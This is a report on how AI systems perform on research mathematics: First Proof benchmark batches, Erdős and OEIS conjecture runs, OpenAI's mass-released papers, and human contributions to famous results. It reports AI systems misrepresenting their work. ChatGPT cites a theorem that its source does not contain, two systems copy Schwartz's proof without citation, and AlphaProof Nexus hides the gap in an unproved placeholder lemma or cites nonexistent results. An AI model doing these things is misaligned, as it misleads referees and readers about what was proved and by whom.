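The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on problem 6, about a kind of lattice built from a tree. Two systems solved it essentially flawlessly, and ChatGPT's solution cost $11. Larry Guth estimates that he spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on problem 4, about how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch surfaces, but no system came close to solving it. According to Lauren Williams, the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but their proofs were further from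 anything in the literature (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, relaying Nature's coverage). Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team adds that on some of them the AI never found the one clever idea it needed, while on others it had the right approach but couldn't complete the details.

In its failed answer to problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it named, one of Guth's own. The theorem was essentially equivalent to the problem, and ChatGPT deduced the result from it in a few lines. ProofCouncil made some real progress, stated clearly that it had not proved the result, and spent $951, more than any system spent on any other problem. Both answers received the verdict "reject", so a system got no credit under the June rules for admitting that it was stuck.

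Referees complained repeatedly that solutions explained the routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one. On problem 8, ProofCouncil's proof relied on a "fact" backed by two citations, one of which covers only a special case while the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

A pass did not always mean a complete answer either. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. Its contributors had proved the inequality for *p* up to 10^-46, and they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except possibly 1/2. It also proved the inequality for two families of fractions, one of which seems to be new, but it did not find the contributors' argument. The referees passed this answer as correct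 and original, although the full question remains open.

### Problem 2 and its referees

Richard Schwartz's problem is about Möbius bands, which are strips of paper given a half twist and taped end to end. A strip that is too short for its width can't be joined this way. In a paper published in 2025, Schwartz proved that a strip of width 1 must be longer than √3, or about 1.73. Mathematicians already knew that any length above that would work. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it on and off for about four.

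In the First Proof version, the strip instead consists of flat triangles with their corners on its two edges. When the band is placed in space, each triangle's side along the edge of the strip must get shorter, and its other two sides must get longer. A length is "realized" if a band of that length fits into space in this way without touching itself. The task is to prove that √3 is the infimum of the realized lengths, which means that none is below √3 and some come arbitrarily close to it.

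Schwartz chose this version so that no system could simply quote the published theorem, which assumes that paper does not stretch. A system would have to find a proof of its own, or else notice that the paper was relevant and translate its argument. Schwartz's own solution has two halves:

1. **No realized length is below √3.** A topological argument shows that two straight segments across the strip must end up in space at right angles to each other, in one plane and without crossing. Comparing their positions on the strip with their positions in space then forces the strip to be longer than √3.
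2. **Lengths just above √3 work.** One starts from a known shape, the triangular Möbius band, and alters it slightly.

Before the test, Schwartz registered a prediction that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Schwartz would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike the published one.

Three of the four systems passed, all with minor revisions, and all three followed Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of the paper line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The second half of its answer was more original and built a band from six triangles. This surprised the referees, and impressed them once they had worked out the notation. UCLA's system reproduced Schwartz's argument, lightly disguised, with the same four labels. It cited two older works on Möbius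 bands but not Schwartz's paper. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that given those citations it was "pretty shocking" that his own paper was missing. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for the second half of its answer, although the first half was the part that followed the paper closely.

Momus failed because it applied the published theorem directly, as though the triangles kept their shape. It also described its solution as only partial.

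Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. The three passes are still evidence of ability, because the systems identified a relevant paper on a differently stated problem and adapted a hard proof to a setting where its theorem does not apply. But Schwartz had already published the central idea. Keeping a solution unpublished therefore doesn't rule out contamination, because a closely related one may already be public.

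Problem 5 is better evidence of originality. The task is to determine whether a randomly fluctuating curve that gets a sharp push wherever its height is exactly zero can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The push is too irregular for the standard methods. Three mathematicians needed four to five weeks to prove that the equilibrium is unique, and they say it took the right mix of people. ProofCouncil proved it in a different way for $313 and established a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

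ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof of problem 5. At the step it called the key point, it cited a theorem as holding everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total weight zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

### October: nine out of ten

The third batch kept the main rules and allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could give negative scores so that a system would do better to return nothing than a wrong proof. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that scores run from −1 to 1, a missing answer scores zero, and an average correctness score of at least 0.5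 counts as a correct solution.

ProofCouncil, now running mainly on newer OpenAI models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, including the one ProofCouncil missed.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in June, though ProofCouncil's gain is two only if it is credited with a problem it lost to technical errors. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each batch had only ten problems, and the problems differed between batches. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem would score from four to eight about 90% of the time, so the OpenAI model's rise from five to seven could be luck. The fall in that model's cost from $117 to $36 is a clearer sign of progress.

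A harness does not always help. MerLean, another academic entry, also used GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, but solved only four problems. The extra steps may have made it worse than a single query to Astra, although it is unclear how much of MerLean's work Astra did.

The negative scores seem to have influenced only one system much. Anthropic's entry, Siege, is a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, and it declined to answer five of the ten problems. A system that answered only when it was right would be useful to mathematicians, but only three of the five answers Siege submitted were correct. That is 60%, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for ProofCouncil, which answered everything.

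Humanize, the fifth entrant, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks. That may well be right, but the test covered only one harness around one model, and MerLean's result shows how much a harness can matter. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027.

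Citations improved more than exposition. GPT-6 Astra cited earlier work adequately in four of its ten solutions, and ProofCouncil did so in seven. The referees still gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions a negative average score for exposition.

### The difference that strict rules make

Jiang and colleagues, a group based mainly at UCLA, later ran a new harness called Ansatz on the second batch and reported passes on all ten problems. They disclose that Ansatz solved eight within a time limit of about six hours per problem. It solved the ninth, Guth's, only after the team lifted the limit and an operator forced the system to consult another model about its strategy. The tenth pass was a partial result on problem 3.

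No mathematician refereed these answers for the study. A language model inside the harness accepted the nine full proofs. The team blocked web access, but by September the human solutions had been public for three months. Ansatz may really be better than the June systems, since it also used a newer model. But under First Proof's rules, the second run on Guth's problem would not have counted, and the other answers would have gone to referees who rejected about half of the answers they reviewed in June.

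### From solved problems to open ones

First Proof comes close to showing conclusively that AI systems can prove research-level lemmas without help during the run. Nobody could steer the systems, pick the best of several attempts or repair a proof before the referees read it. The organisers accept donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models they test, but they publish the solutions, logs and referee reports so that others can check their verdicts.

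People still chose the problems, though, and chose only ones with a short proof. In the June results, systems did not do better when the question told them what to prove. Systems passed two of the four problems that stated the result and five of the six that left the answer for the system to find. With so few problems this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the scores do not depend mainly on being told what to prove. A system could still fail by choosing the wrong answer, as Momus did on problems 1 and 8, where it spent its attempts trying to prove false statements.

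The bigger advantage is probably that people had already found these proofs, most of them within days or weeks. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October at an average cost of $3.60 per problem. It solved 3% of the 68 open Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected, with a budget of up to $300 for each. The two tests are not equivalent, since Bloom chose the Erdős problems partly for their difficulty and the model had to write its proofs in Lean.

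## What share of open problems do AI systems solve when every attempt is counted?

When researchers count every problem they gave an AI system, the share it solved ranges from zero to 44%. The choice of problems accounts for much of that range. Systems have done best on conjectures that few people had worked on. In a September 2026 test, four of five models solved none of the Erdős problems that a specialist had picked for difficulty and interest.

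Most announcements don't give enough information to calculate the share of problems solved because, as Tao complains, they leave out the failures. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the price of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this as the cost of each solution and points out that OpenAI did not mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The model's success rate would be 100% if it tried only those ten problems but 1% if it tried 1,000, and the number of attempts can't be determined from the proofs.

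### Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's database then marked as open. Feng and colleagues count four of its answers as new solutions. The other attempts dropped out at several stages:

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate answer that passed the Verifier | 212 | 30% |
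| Answer that experts could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New solution, complete or partial | 4 | 0.6% |
| New and complete solution | 2 | 0.3% |

The count drops from 63 to 13 because the 50 vacuous answers addressed an easier question than the one Erdős meant. A grader who checked only the logic would have reported a success rate of 9% instead of 1.9%.

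The team sorted the remaining 13 answers into four categories:

- **Autonomous resolution (2 problems).** Aletheia found the first known solution to the whole problem, as it did for problem 1051.
- **Partial solution (2).** The database listed several questions under one number, and Aletheia was the first to answer one of them.
- **Independent rediscovery (4).** Aletheia found a proof, and people later found an older one in the literature. Problem 935 is an example.
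- **Literature identification (5).** Aletheia located a published solution that the database had missed.

The last two categories show that at least nine of the 700 problems were never open, and nobody knows how many more were not.

Experts had to read 200 answers to find four new solutions. Only 31.5% of the graded answers to the Erdős problems were even technically correct, compared with over 82% of the answers Aletheia gave on doctoral-level exercises, where it answered fewer than 60% of the questions. The two tests used different Gemini models, but much of the gap is probably because Aletheia could solve so few of the Erdős problems.

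Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct proofs and 20% of false ones. If a system writes correct proofs for 60 of 100 exercises and false ones for the other 40, the verifier passes 54 correct proofs and 8 false ones, so 87% of the proofs it passes are correct. Now suppose the system writes correct proofs for 20 of 700 open problems and false ones for the other 680. The same verifier passes 18 correct proofs and 136 false ones, so 12% of the proofs it passes are correct. The percentage drops because a much larger share of the system's proofs are false.

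### Formal proof search on 353 statements

Researchers can avoid reading many false proofs by accepting only those that Lean has checked. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, which works this way. It starts from a Lean file that contains the conjecture, with the word "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean provisionally accepts this word as a placeholder. Copies of a Gemini model then edit the file. They can break the proof into smaller statements, leave a placeholder under each, and pass individual pieces to AlphaProof, an older system trained on olympiad problems. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs so that later attempts tend to build on the promising ones. The search succeeds when no placeholder is left.

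The team ran this system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and Google staff had by then written in Lean. The system ran at most 3,000 episodes on each statement, where an episode is a session of many steps by one copy of the model. It proved nine statements, or 2.5%.

Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems; the Lean library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They judged that the system had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

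The answer to the first part of Problem 741 depends on how density is defined. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers. It asks whether one can always split the set in two so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Mathematicians have several definitions of density because, for some sets, the share never settles on one value as one counts higher. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

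In a sample of problems the system failed to solve, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it often moved the whole difficulty into one helper statement that was much the same as the conjecture. It then left that statement unproved, marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry". The model did this even when told not to. In other cases it left a placeholder under a "known result" that did not exist. A referee might have missed either gap in an ordinary written proof, but neither affected the count, since Lean does not accept a proof with a placeholder as finished.

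Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem but acknowledge that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems were solvable. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or roughly $11,800 for each of the nine proofs. The real figure may well be higher because the failed searches ran until they reached the limit.

The same caution applies to their comparison with a much simpler agent, which only alternates between writing Lean code and reading the error messages. This agent also proved all nine statements, although it cost more on the hardest ones. But the team tested it only on statements that the full system had already proved, so the test can't show how many of the 353 it would have solved, or whether it would have solved any that the full system missed.

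### The same 492 conjectures, three months later

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried their system on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database where contributors record number sequences and guesses about them. From 2,649 open conjectures, they had Gemini pick 500 that looked interesting, were not famous and seemed suitable for automatic proof. They dropped eight for technical reasons. The system proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%. Because Gemini had picked conjectures that seemed suitable for automatic proof, the share for all 2,649 might be lower.

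In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to newer models, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. To resolve a conjecture, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, scores ranged from 29% to 44%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

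One of the conjectures, which a contributor proposed in 2025, is that when the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to *n*² are each divided by *n*, the remainders never add up to more than (*n*² − 1)/2. For *n* = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. A model proved this for every *n* at a cost of $86. Other conjectures were false, including one from 2013 that a model disproved with a counterexample at *n* = 550,172, which would be hard to find by hand.

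This comes closest to a controlled comparison over time, since the problems were identical and the cost per solved conjecture was similar. The share rose from 9% to 30% with models released two to three months after the one in AlphaProof Nexus. The harness also changed, but to a simpler one that gave the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed the remaining budget. Scores did not improve when Adamczewski added helper agents and persistent memory, or a library of 476,000 papers. The rise is therefore probably due mainly to the better models.

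Spending more also helped, but each tenfold increase raised the share of solved conjectures by only about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution.

However, the conjectures are probably easy by the standards of open problems. Adamczewski thinks that most had received little attention. For 47% of the conjectures, the database entry for the sequence lists no papers or links, and one contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Some of the Lean statements may also be wrong in ways that make them easier to prove. A 30% success rate on these conjectures is therefore weak evidence of how AI systems would do on problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve.

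### The hardest Erdős problems

The *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark tests those problems. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open on his site in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

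Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by settling two conjectures. It disproved the one in problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218, and proved the one in problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution at Astra's success rate.

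The score depends on the budget limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra could therefore spend up to $572 on each problem. With this extra budget it also disproved problem 1 for $405, but the team did not count the result because it was over the intended limit. If they had, the score would have been 4%.

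That uncounted result, on problem 1, is arguably the most striking of the three. The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

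Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers the scores, because a model may find an argument but use up its budget before it finishes the code. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, the proof that resolved the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. No model could have written that for $300. The 3% score therefore underestimates how often Astra can find the mathematics.

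By 29 October, Epoch AI had listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved, with or without AI. Astra solved five of these in Epoch AI's own attempts, some of which had larger budgets. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The 25% combines the results of everyone who tried, and nobody knows how many attempts they made, so it is not a success rate for any one system.

### OpenAI's catalogue

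OpenAI announced that release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which appeared on 6 October 2026 along with a public repository of papers by an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem and its related papers. The model therefore produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

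*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 problems further. OpenAI considers about 234 of them (63%) fully solved. The model solved special cases of about 100 more (27%), and the remaining 37 or so fit neither description. If only full solutions count, the success rate falls from 9% to about 6%.

The evidence that the proofs are correct varies. About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of 372, come with a proof in Lean. For the others, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) quotes the repository's warning that some "could have issues". By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The three withdrawals probably explain why Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts instead of the original 722. Specialists had had only four days to read the more than 700 papers, so the number of errors may be much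 larger than these few withdrawals suggest.

Errors could also spread from one paper to another. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists relies on two other new results from the same release. A mistake in either would leave a gap in this proof too, so the 372 successes are not all independent.

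Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, nobody steered the model during those runs. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word for the rest. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure. It was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. This proof probably took far more computing time than the average of three hours per result, and it should not count as evidence of what a single prompt can do.

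### Why the rates do not form a trend

| System | Source | Problems tried | Check on the proofs | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems, all those marked open | Experts | 4, two of them partly | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements, all those available in Lean | Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures, Gemini's selection | Lean | 44 | 9% |
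| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adamczewski | The same 492 | Lean | 147 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 Erdős conjectures, Bloom's selection | Lean | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model | Leech and colleagues | About 4,000 problems, OpenAI's selection | Lean for about 42% | 372, at least 27% of them partly | 9% |

The rows run roughly in order of time. The figures in the last column rise sharply until August and then fall sharply, mainly because the problems changed. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a sample of OEIS conjectures but none of Bloom's 68 problems, even though it had a larger budget for each of Bloom's. Even the three sets of Erdős problems differ. Aletheia's 700 included obscure questions that nobody had tried seriously, while Bloom deliberately left such questions out.

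The standards of success also differ. Feng and colleagues searched the literature for earlier solutions and ruled out nine of the 13 correct answers. Nobody could have searched as thoroughly for all 372 of OpenAI's problems in the few days before the first counts appeared. OpenAI's 9% also includes special cases, which would not have counted as solutions in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Counting only complete solutions makes the figures a little more comparable. By that measure, Aletheia solved 0.3% of its problems in December 2025 and OpenAI's model solved about 6% in October 2026, a 20-fold difference. Some of that difference is surely real progress, since models also improved greatly on the fixed set of OEIS conjectures. But OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems, and a different choice could have made its figure much higher or lower.

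### How a low rate yields hundreds of results

A system that solves only 9.3% of the problems it is given will still produce 372 results from 4,000 problems. A mathematician could not work this way, because a serious attempt may take months and few careers would survive nine failures for each success. The failures are cheap for a company, since Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If every failed attempt cost as much, attempting all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per solved problem.

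Epoch AI's repeated attempts suggest that the chance of success varies widely between problems, so an average rate of 9% does not mean that each problem has a 9% chance of being solved. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. In total, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the successes would have been spread over about 13 different problems rather than five. The budgets and the agent's settings varied between attempts, but probably not enough to explain this difference.

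A low overall rate seems to come from a few problems that a system can solve fairly reliably and many that it can hardly ever solve. Trying thousands of problems once is useful because nobody can tell beforehand which ones the system can solve, and a single pass finds many of them. Trying the same problems again yields less. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and ended up with five solved problems.

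Success rates on open problems could fall even as AI systems improve, because each large run solves some of the easier problems and leaves a harder set for the next system.

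## What did people contribute to the best-known AI results?

As far as the public record shows, people chose the problems behind the best-known results and AI systems found most of the arguments. The cases differ mainly in how much people guided the systems while they worked. The eigenweights paper, Anderson's conjecture and the unit distance conjecture each took little more than a single prompt. Mathematicians guided the systems' work on the Riemann hypothesis and one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Published accounts include too little about human guidance to classify the Jacobian counterexample, OpenAI's ten proofs or the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

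### Three results close to a single prompt

The eigenweights paper, from early 2026, is the best documented of these cases. Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley who also works with Google DeepMind, and two colleagues asked how to calculate the constants called eigenweights in general. Aletheia received the question in three queries, answered it without further help and also settled several other questions they had left open. Feng and colleagues have published the prompts, the raw outputs and a summary of the exchange that they call an interaction card.

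Feng also wrote the final paper and co-led the project that built the agent, Aletheia. Someone in that position can word the question precisely and recognise a wrong answer, which most users of an AI system could not do. That help is valuable, even though Aletheia received none of it during the run.

People did even less on Anderson's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra. A team at Peking University gave it to two agents. Rethlas found the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and Archon turned it into a Lean proof. The work took 80 hours, and the team reports that people did nothing in that time except fetch restricted files the agents could not get themselves. Fetching a file is clerical work if the agent named the one it wanted, but it would be a hint about the approach if a person decided which paper was worth reading.

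The unit distance conjecture is much better known. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points with unit spacing has 1,998,000 such pairs, about two per point. A finer grid has more if its spacing is chosen so that more of its distances equal one. Erdős conjectured that, for any positive ε, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough, so it can never grow much faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed the limit.

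OpenAI has published the prompt, so readers can judge whether it contained a hint. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, and a Lean version followed. But readers can't tell from the opening prompt whether anybody intervened later, how many times the model tried, or how many other famous problems it failed to solve. Unit distance belongs in this group because nothing on record suggests that anyone steered the model. This is weaker evidence than the published outputs for eigenweights.

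### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or flips volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land in the same place.

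The conjecture holds in one dimension because a polynomial with constant nonzero slope is a straight line and never takes the same value twice. It fails in three dimensions, where Alpöge's map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same point.

Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. Checking the result required only calculating the determinant and substituting the three points. Somebody had confirmed it in Lean before Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

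Roytburg's article doesn't describe the prompt or the exchange that followed, and Alpöge did not respond to a request for comment. Those details matter because someone or something probably had an idea about where to look for the counterexample. In a July post, Tao judged that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The idea may have come from Fable, but Alpöge could well have supplied it himself. According to Roytburg, he has spent a decade using algorithms on exactly this kind of problem.

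Mathew's related complaint was that one can check the answer, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. A full transcript might show where the map came from and whose idea it was.

Buzzard thinks that people contribute most by asking the right question, and calls machines' attempts at it "abysmal". His view fits the eigenweights case well, since Feng and his colleagues came up with a question nobody had asked. It fits the Jacobian conjecture less well, because Ott-Heinrich Keller posed that question and Mathew only had to pick it from the famous open problems. Choosing the problem can therefore be a large contribution or a very small one.

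### OpenAI's ten proofs and the missing citations

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August have far more documentation than the Jacobian counterexample, but they are no easier to classify. OpenAI released a paper, Lean versions of the results and a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its reasoning logs. It did not release the logs or the prompts, which Willison particularly wanted to see. A reconstruction is a poor substitute for a transcript because it can easily leave out dead ends and may also leave out a suggestion from staff.

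The dispute over the ten proofs was about a different human contribution, the earlier papers that the model drew on. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two complaints.

One complaint comes from Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and concerns sphere packing, or how densely equal balls can fill a space. OpenAI's paper improves the best known limit on the density in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. The proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as new, although Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Miller accuses the company of deliberately and systematically "running roughshod" over earlier work, and says this points to research misconduct.

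The other complaint is about a question in group theory. A group is sofic if ways of shuffling a finite set of objects can approximate it well, in a precise sense. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model showed that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and some colleagues found that the key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

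Fournier-Facio objects to the publicity. OpenAI said in its announcement that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". He doesn't blame the OpenAI mathematicians, who he says did their best to give proper credit in the paper.

OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper that week and reworded the announcement.

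Miller's complaint about the missing citation is serious. If the central argument of a proof has been in print for ten years, the paper has to cite it, whether a person or a model wrote the passage. The claim that OpenAI left the citation out deliberately is much harder to support. The model may have picked up the argument in training, and the staff who read the proof may not have recognised it, which would make the omission careless rather than dishonest.

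The sentence in the announcement is narrowly defensible because the earlier papers supplied tools without settling the main question. But most readers would have wrongly concluded that mathematicians had been stuck for ten years.

The two complaints show that some of the model's best ideas came from mathematicians who never used it, but not that people steered it. Feng and colleagues insist that a person must answer for a paper's attributions as well as its mathematics.

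### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of human guidance, because he has described his own part in it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the count of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

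According to the note, Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two different ideas that both appeared in a much simpler related problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the original problem.

The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about curves over finite number systems, for which a version of the hypothesis also holds. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each point. If the function can have at most 100,000 zeros, counting repetitions, and each point accounts for 100 of them, the curve has at most 1,000 points.

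Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because mathematicians detect them by differentiating and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that the toy setting led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which needs about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or 1,000 if *X* is a million. Alpöge says that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

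The note leaves some doubt about who had the central idea. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) credits Claude with the chain of theta lifts. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, however, earlier ideas "led us" to the chain, and Claude is credited only with its length. After weeks of joint work, Alpöge himself may not be able to separate his contribution from Claude's. He also has an interest in the answer because he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. He published the day after Anthropic went public. He concedes that the timing was bad but denies a commercial motive.

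Other people and other AI results also contributed. In August, Claude produced a partial result on the zeta function as a by-product of a staff member's request. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied how the result related to earlier work, while another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version. The final stage started from an AI-generated result by a rival company, OpenAI, about a determinant named after Stepanov. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs for about six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of that result on 6 October to 16 November.

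Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, dozens of volunteers had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. It congratulates Alpöge and doesn't mention Claude, although 虎嗅网 reports that Claude wrote one of the checking programs.

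Nobody has written the proof up for human readers yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to do so ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until somebody shortens it, mathematicians can't tell how much of the proof rests on Alpöge's initial idea and how much on what Claude added.

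### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

The next famous proof needed much less human guidance, at least for its main theorem. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers based on the work of Cogentic, a multi-agent system that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and DeepMind, was the only human collaborator.

The problem is about number systems in which factorisation into primes is not unique. If one adds √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Each such system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The 5-torsion is the set of elements for which five copies add up to the identity. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2 across all imaginary quadratic fields, the family that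 includes the √−5 example.

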